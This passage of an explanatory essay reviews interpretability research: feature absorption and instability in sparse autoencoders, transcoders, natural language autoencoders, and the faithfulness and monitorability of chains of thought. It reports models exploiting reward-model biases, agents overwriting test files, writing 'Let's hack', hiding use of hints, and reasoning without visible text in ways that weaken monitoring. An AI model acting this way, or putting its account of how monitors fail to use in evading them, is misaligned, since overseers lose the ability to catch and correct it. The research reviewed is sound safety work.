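An SAE with a separate latent for each feature can reconstruct this activation perfectly, with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" latent instead has a direction of length 1 that points halfway between the two feature directions, it can reconstruct the same activation by itself at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short", but it can still fire for "sun" and "seven". The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours the less accurate description.

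Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and demonstrate it with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature, active 5% of the time, appear only alongside another that was active 25% of the time. The SAE's latent for the more common feature then stayed off whenever the rarer one was present. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the pair's average L1 penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27.

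An SAE for Gemma 2 2B provides a real example. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. Switching it off had little effect once the researchers had removed the part of the latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. So the network used a first-letter feature for this word, but anyone watching only the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

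Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Because of absorption, someone who uses a "deception" latent as an alarm could miss some deceptive cases.

Feature splitting is less troublesome. A small SAE may have one latent for "starts with L" where a larger one has separate latents for capital "L" and lower-case "l". Both descriptions can be accurate, and either may be useful.

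Newer SAE designs try to represent such structure directly. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges latents in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses first letters and families of concepts to test its design for absorption. These tests only work for concepts that researchers already know how to detect, so a good score doesn't rule out absorption of a concept that nobody checked.

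### Larger SAEs and smaller parts

If SAEs found a network's true features, a large enough SAE might give a complete list of the network's basic parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They use "canonical" to mean unique, complete and indivisible.

To test for completeness, the researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs of the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two SAEs of Gemma 2 2B. Adding a latent unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding one that resembled an existing latent usually made the reconstruction worse because the same information was counted twice, so the researchers replaced the existing latent instead.

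For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure" that has no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. On inputs that activate this latent, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the larger SAE's increase.

A larger SAE can also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This is sparser, but it uses a single latent for "blue square" even though the network represents blue and square separately.

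Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and the second had 2,304, of which about four were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

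The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its training favours sparse descriptions. So the experiment shows that people can often break a latent down further, but not that the pieces are the network's basic features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose asked whether two SAEs of the same size find the same features if they see the same data in the same order and only their random starting weights differ. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

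SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and with nine seeds, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, though the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

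These percentages depend heavily on how the SAEs are trained. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and longer training increased agreement. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. A lecturer who quotes the 30% figure should therefore say which SAE it comes from.

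Latents that don't match between seeds aren't necessarily noise. Two people can describe positions on the same map using different axes, one with north and east and the other with northeast and northwest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. A minority almost never reappeared, but in every run these latents together covered much the same region of activation space.

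Removing the unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one to allow for how rarely they fire. This is good evidence that the stable latents capture more of what the network uses. But a stable latent can still be misleading, because absorption comes from the training objective and a new seed may well produce the same gap.

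### Random networks and random latents

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with randomized weights. A language model described each latent, and the researchers tested whether the description helped predict which tokens would activate it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar.

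In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should, while in the random networks they continued to respond to one or a few particular tokens. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a latent for a single word may describe that information correctly. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

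Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew every true feature. They put 3,200 feature directions into a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

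They then compared ordinary SAEs of real language models with SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs did almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

This doesn't show that trained latents are random. "Close" here meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction that started at right angles to a true feature could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Training therefore improves the latents, but the usual scores are poor evidence that it has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict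 against SAEs.

### Reconstruction error and practical tasks

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, one fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance with about 160 active latents. Researchers often add the missing part back as an error term so that the model behaves normally while they study the latents. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study in which removing these error terms severely disrupted the model. The interpreted parts of the computation had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 would mean matching the full model's performance, so the uninterpreted part contained something important.

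Latents can also be compared with simple classifiers. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify a token's first letter from Gemma's activations. In every SAE they tried, the probe did better than the best single latent for each letter, which shows that the activations contained first-letter information that no single latent captured as well.

A probe requires labelled examples of something researchers already want to detect, whereas an SAE can suggest things they hadn't considered. Another advantage, mentioned in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), is that an SAE can split a classifier's evidence into many parts, which existing tools can be used to describe. But the paper also reports that some descriptions were wrong and that some latents had no apparent connection to the task they helped with.

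Anthropic's researchers tested SAEs on a more open-ended problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit fictional reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and the agent had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them. An SAE trained on general text didn't reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

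### Evidence that some latents matter

Changing a latent and observing the network gives much better evidence than reading a list of examples. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", a latent for Texas became active. When the researchers suppressed this latent and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

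If the latents had nothing to do with states, this prediction would probably have failed. The researchers also checked the original model's answer, not just a simplified copy's. The experiment supports the interpretation of these two latents in this task, though they may play other roles elsewhere. Researchers would ideally compare such an intervention with one that uses random directions, since Korznikov and colleagues showed that random directions can also support a fair amount of editing.

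Some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, or even half of them, may also reflect real computation, although they look like mistakes in a description meant to be sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such latents can represent useful information, such as a token's position in the text.

### The weak and strong hypotheses

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The Texas experiment supports the weak version, but no number of similar results would establish the strong one.

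Some researchers hoped to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. Smith argues that this also requires every direction to have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A program may need a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step, even though the variable doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a direction in a model played a similar role, examples of text that activate it might reveal very little.

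A network may also contain knowledge without having a direction for it. A chess program can move its knights correctly through many small calculations working together, with no single part that represents the rule. In a later review of *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and should have called the essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". His argument against treating a list of features as exhaustive is convincing, but it is compatible with using SAEs to find particular features.

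### What a course can claim

The phrase "true features" combines several conditions, and the evidence for them differs:

| Condition | Result so far |
|---|---|
| The latent fires whenever the property is present | Often not met, because of absorption |
| The network uses the latent's direction | Met for some latents that researchers have tested by intervention |
| Another training run finds the same latent | Depends on the latent and the SAE's settings |
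| The latents form a complete list of basic parts | Not met in the SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied |

A single latent can count as a feature under stated conditions if researchers have checked when it fires and what happens when they change it. For a whole set of latents, they can say at most that it is meant to be the network's features. Training a larger SAE, the remedy implied by the phrase "true features", is only a partial fix for an incomplete set. It may add missing features, but it may also merge separate ones.

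A lecturer who shows the first-letter latent from Gemma could use this caption: "This latent fires on most tokens that start with S. It does not fire on 'short', although the network also represents that word's first letter."

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Much recent work uses transcoders, which partly address the objection that an SAE doesn't account for what the network does. An SAE reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of the network from its input, so the transcoder's latents have to help reproduce a step of the computation. The Texas and California latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to several later layers.

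Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs of how latents lead to the model's next token. The graphs also contain error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. These nodes make the simplified model's output match the original's exactly on the prompt under study, so the match isn't evidence that the latents are the network's features.

A better measure is the replacement score, the fraction of influence from the input to the predicted token that passes through latents without touching an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a new way of distributing active latents across layers. The method scored 0.04 higher than an otherwise similar one with the same number of latents per token. This is modest progress on the unexplained part of the computation.

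The usual method for building these graphs holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graphs don't explain why the model draws on some earlier tokens and not others. Šekrst and Geld point out that a transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the original network's. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models but did worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

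*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". These latents correspond to something in the original network, but researchers might have learned as much by studying the neurons directly.

Researchers also adapt SAEs to particular tasks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole message instead of on each token's activations. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the strongest latents of a per-token SAE concerned numerical reasoning, while the strongest latent of the averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Both descriptions are useful, which fits Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a decomposition for its purpose.

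### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of latents with sentences. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both copies to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. Their versions for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

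This objective has the same weakness as an SAE's, because a text can help rebuild an activation without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which such texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes did better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts often made false claims about what the model had read, though usually on a related subject. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims reliably. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, by whether it is both true of the activation and grounded in it.

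The method can still find things that SAEs miss. In the test with the fictional biases, agents using it discovered the root cause without access to the model's training data. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model being investigated, so its output may reflect what that model had learned in training as well as the activation. That helps an auditor find the problem, but it makes success in the test weaker evidence that every sentence of the output describes the activation.

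Interventions support some of the explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the explanation. They changed the model's activation by the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations, and about half the time the model switched to the new rhyme. They also changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations of how the model expected its answers to be scored, and the model gave that kind of answer less often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice but argue that this doesn't show the activation was a belief about reward. It could also have represented the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer.

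For that reason, MAIA's statement that these autoencoders can reveal what models think but don't say needs a qualification. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across tokens and checking them by another method. In one case, Opus 4.6 answered 491 to a sum even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that latents for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the question.

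## Whether reading a chain of thought is interpretability

A chain of thought needs no verbalizer, because the model has already put it into words. This makes it convenient for overseeing models at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text it writes while planning them.

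### Reading text and examining activations

Monitoring a chain of thought means reading text the model wrote. Researchers who study a network's internals look at its activations instead. To test whether an activation affects the answer, they change the activation and check whether the answer changes as they predicted, as in the experiment that replaced activations representing Texas with ones representing California.

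The two approaches can give different accounts of the same answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. An attribution graph showed that the model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

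The model produced that explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced it. A chain of thought is harder to classify because it comes before the answer and the model takes it as input while generating the rest, so it can be one of the causes of the answer.

For this test, interpretability means correctly identifying which part of a model's computation produced an output, where changing that part changes the output as predicted. Some people use the word more loosely, for anything that makes a model's behaviour easier to follow. A chain of thought would count under that looser meaning, but so would a well-organized answer.

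### Legible, faithful and monitorable text

A chain of thought is legible if a person can read and follow it. It is faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the answer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, so monitorability doesn't depend on the chain of thought alone.

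An unfaithful chain of thought can still reveal misconduct. Suppose a coding agent writes that its task is impossible, so it will overwrite the test file. The task is actually possible, and the agent cheats because its prompt mentions grading. The stated reason is wrong, but a monitor that reads "overwrite the test file" can still stop the agent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives real examples of models writing what they were about to do, such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

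A readable chain of thought can also omit the cause of an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought gave reasons for B on its merits and never mentioned the pattern.

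Even a harmless chain of thought can leave out part of the computation. A model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 may write that the third side is 16, then use the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change, and answer 30. A reader who followed the first steps would get 33.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures legibility and coverage rather than faithfulness directly, because nobody can interpret a network's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4. Text in a language the user can't read may score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

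Emmons and colleagues applied this to five reasoning models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult tests, and counted only correct answers. Every model averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. However, high coverage shows only that a person could get from the text to the answer. It doesn't show that the model did, because a model that remembered the answer and then wrote out a textbook derivation would also get full marks. They chose difficult tests to make this less likely.

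### How many papers call it interpretability

Barez and colleagues also estimated how often researchers treat a chain of thought as interpretability. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to 5 June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. A program retrieved the four most relevant passages from each paper, and GPT-4o classified the paper based on those passages. It classified 244 papers as claiming to have made a model, dataset or other system interpretable by using a chain of thought, and another 34 as only describing the technique as interpretable.

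The instructions to GPT-4o began by stating that a chain of thought is not interpretable, which may have influenced its judgements. When Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83. GPT-4o rarely found a claim where they saw none (a rate of 5%), so in most disagreements it had missed a claim or confused the two kinds. The true number could therefore be higher than 244.

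The claim was more common in papers on autonomous vehicles (17 of 27) and medicine (16 of 42), though these groups are small. The count shows how researchers used the word up to mid-2025. Some may have meant only that people can follow the text, so the 244 were not necessarily all mistaken.

### The hint experiments

Much of the evidence that reasoning text is unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. A researcher adds a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a question. If this makes the model switch to C, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

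One trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model invented some of the arithmetic in a derivation that arrived at 4. An analysis of the model's internals found that the written steps had little effect on the answer.

The percentages depend on the test as well as the model. In a separate study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't trained for long reasoning. These results are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

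*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a chain of thought that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete instead of unfaithful. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, does many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account must leave some out. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three small Llama and Gemma models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then gave the failed ones other tests, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for one Llama model when the hint was a professor's opinion, and mostly in fewer than 20% for the other two models. They later included reasoning models in their study and reached the same conclusion.

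They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for the Gemma model at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, arguing that the rate would stay flat if the model were truly unfaithful. This argument is weak, because the rate rises with k whenever a single chain has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 will do so 81% of the time, but someone who reads only one chain still has a 90% chance of not seeing the hint mentioned. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

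A better argument comes from the causal analysis. Even when the chain of thought didn't mention a hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through it. The text is therefore more than decoration, but it can affect an answer without revealing why the model chose it, so someone who needs to find out about the hint can't rely on reading it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines the more practical question of whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor models, and its experiments suggest that it might. METR recommends thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model with long tasks than as a story about the model's reasoning. A model can follow a hint without a scratchpad, so hint experiments may be weak evidence about tasks that need one.

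### The text as working memory

Korbak and colleagues explain why some tasks need a scratchpad. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, L. Activations at one layer can affect only higher layers, for the same token or later ones. Information gets from the top of the network back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it back in. The longest possible sequence of dependent computations before an answer is therefore

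(n + 1) · L

layers, where n is the number of tokens written before the answer. With 50 layers and no written reasoning, the limit is 50. With 100 tokens of reasoning it is 5,050. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit, because the model processes all of the prompt's tokens in parallel.

If a task takes more dependent steps than fit into L layers, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues describe the text in this role as working memory. They also claim that people can understand the text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary sense. This second claim doesn't follow from the architecture, and training could make it false.

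The best argument for counting the reading of a chain of thought as interpretability is that, on a hard enough task, some of the computation happens in the text. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models had to write out their reasoning to do such tasks, and monitors could read it. If developers reward only the final answer, reinforcement learning also acts on the text much as it acts on activations, changing it only so far as this helps the answer.

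Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to reason in text when it doesn't have to. Many of the most useful statements found in chains of thought, such as "Let's hack", may be due to this tendency, which training can change more easily.

A model may also need its chain of thought to reach an answer without writing down the part a monitor needs. Planning how to move money between accounts may take many written steps, but deciding to steal it takes only one, which could happen within a single pass through the network. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, monitoring sometimes failed even though the model demonstrably needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. The text therefore can't have been a justification for an answer the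 model had already worked out.

### A disagreement among researchers

Some interpretability researchers regard the study of chains of thought as part of their field. Zaman and Srivastava call the chain of thought an interpretability tool and want researchers to examine it with several methods, including causal ones. Barez and colleagues accept that it is useful for communicating with people, but say it isn't enough for interpretability without further checks. Such checks include deleting or paraphrasing a step to see whether the answer changes, and altering the activations associated with that step.

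The disagreement affects which safety measures people favour. At a workshop on monitoring in July 2026, some participants wanted models to do all their reasoning in text, and some even favoured banning recurrent architectures, which can keep computing without writing anything. An interpretability researcher who attended thought models could not put all their reasoning into text, because they do a great deal of computation for every token they write. He argued for better tools for examining internal states. Many of the others were less worried about misleading text, since current models are not good at producing it deliberately. That is a reasonable description of models in mid-2026 but a poor basis for planning, because abilities change quickly.

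### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is easier to measure than faithfulness, because a tester can compare a monitor's verdict with something already known about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention: researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the text why the behaviour changed.
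- Process: experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, for example the theorems that a proof could use, and test whether a monitor can identify the one the model took.
- Outcome-property: researchers measure a property of the result independently, such as whether code cheats on its tests, and check whether a monitor can predict it from the reasoning or actions.

The score, called g-mean², is the proportion of cases with the property that the monitor flags, multiplied by the proportion of cases without the property that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest answers scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released the code for the score and most of the datasets.

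In December 2025, OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and final answers. The models were hard to monitor in one test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

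The monitor also did better when researchers asked the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on these evaluations, adds that a weak monitor watching a strong model does better with more time to reason, especially if it can read the chain of thought.

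These results support using chains of thought to detect misconduct, but none of the three types requires the text to record the whole computation. OpenAI calls monitoring complementary to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. When a monitor misses cheating, developers can use a stronger monitor, let the model reason for longer or ask it another question. But if the text left out the cause altogether, they may have to examine activations.

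### When training makes the text less informative

In OpenAI's 2025 study of two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Other experiments had found that training made reasoning text misleading. A framework published in 2026 accounts for the difference by splitting the reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the chain of thought.

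A coding model might be rewarded for passing tests and penalized whenever its chain of thought discusses cheating. If the tests are easy to cheat on, the best way to pass them is to cheat, but the model is penalized for describing this honestly. Under the framework, these rewards are in conflict, and it predicts that monitorability will fall. If the penalty is replaced with a reward for writing in capital letters, the model can still write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS", so the rewards are orthogonal and should do no harm. If it is replaced with a reward for sound reasoning steps that also lead to better answers, the rewards are aligned, and monitorability may improve.

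The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks: tracking a series of coin flips and inserting a hidden flaw into code. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin task, a length penalty was enough to cause a conflict, because the model switched to abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why there was no effect in some earlier experiments. The framework assumes that the chain of thought is informative at the start of training and that the important computation happens in it.

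OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly, but not entirely, reassuring.

Training can also make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought has high mutual information with its output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model writes the same paragraph before safe and unsafe answers, that paragraph has no mutual information with the safety of the answer. The method improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their text less informative, and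 it also helped models without that history. But text can predict an answer without giving its cause, since text that only states the answer predicts it perfectly. Bakker and Anwar partly address this worry with evidence that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

### Harder problems without written reasoning

By late 2026, models could solve much harder problems than before without writing anything down first. In tests by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable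 are weakening, some faster than expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to models' ability to do more without written reasoning. This ability was greater in models that had lower perplexity before further training, meaning that they predicted the next token better. Some changes to the architecture also increased it. OpenAI treats this ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures.

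Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations (quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*). The December 2025 finding that frontier models were fairly monitorable therefore can't be assumed to hold for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such changes.

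These findings reduce the number of tasks the working-memory argument covers, but they don't refute it. An ordinary transformer still can't exceed (n + 1) · L layers of dependent computation. Better pretraining lets it do more useful work within the first L layers, so a task that once required written steps may no longer require them, as Korbak and colleagues anticipated. Tests chosen in 2025 because models had to reason in text may therefore need replacing with harder ones.

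A looped transformer can raise the limit by passing its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With 50 layers and four loops, it can perform 200 layers of dependent computation before writing its first token. An ordinary transformer with 50 layers would have to write three tokens to reach the same depth, and an observer could read them. draganover cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer.

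*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found that frontier models can do some reasoning that leaves no trace in the text. The experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use or whether it would conceal misconduct.

Some experimental models replace written reasoning steps with internal states that never become words. Because there is no chain of thought to read, monitoring their reasoning already requires interpretability methods, either training probes on the activations or decoding the states into text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones on mathematics and question answering, and found that whether they were harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor.

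A lecturer in December 2026 could fairly say, "Reading a chain of thought is monitoring. It is also interpretability when the model needs the text to solve the task, uses words in their ordinary sense, and changes its answer as expected when we edit the text. Models need the text for fewer tasks than they did a year ago."

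## What education research says about examples, analogies and overgeneralization

Even when a lecturer states those conditions clearly, students may remember only that reading a chain of thought is interpretability. When a student applies a concept to cases that lack its defining conditions, education researchers call it overgeneralization. They have mostly studied it in subjects such as grammar, physics, biology and medicine.

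### Examples and non-examples

Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill (1972) tried to cause particular errors in students learning to recognize trochaic metre, in which a stressed syllable comes before an unstressed one, as in "Once upon a midnight dreary". An iambic line, such as "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day", reverses the order and so is a non-example.

The researchers controlled how hard the examples were, judging this by how many other students could recognize them from a definition alone. They also controlled how much the examples differed in ways that don't matter, such as subject. Finally, they either matched each example with a non-example that resembled it in those irrelevant ways or left the two unmatched. From these choices they predicted what students would get wrong:

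| Examples | Non-examples | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard, varied | Matched | Correct classification |
| Hard only, varied | Unmatched | Overgeneralization: students accept lines that aren't trochaic |
| Easy only, varied | Matched | Undergeneralization: students reject the harder trochaic lines |
| Easy to hard, all similar | Unmatched | Misconception: students treat an irrelevant shared feature as the definition |

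The students' errors matched the predictions. In *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, Tennyson used the same approach to teach adverbs to 260 seventh-grade pupils, varying the difficulty of the sentences and the irrelevant features they shared.

Many lessons on Goodhart's law use a set of examples like the one in the last row. The boat, the long-winded assistant and the flattering assistant are all scored by a badly chosen measure, so a student may conclude that cheating always comes from a bad measure. A matched non-example would look almost the same. Suppose two coding agents both pass their tests without solving the problem. One has noticed that the tests check only three inputs, and the other has overwritten the test file. Better tests would stop the first agent but not the second.

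### Analogies that outlast their warnings

In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) studied more advanced learners. They collected medical students' misconceptions about the heart, blood vessels and muscles from open-ended discussions. Many could each be traced to a single analogy that had helped the students at first. These misconceptions appeared even where teachers and textbooks had stressed that the analogy was inadequate.

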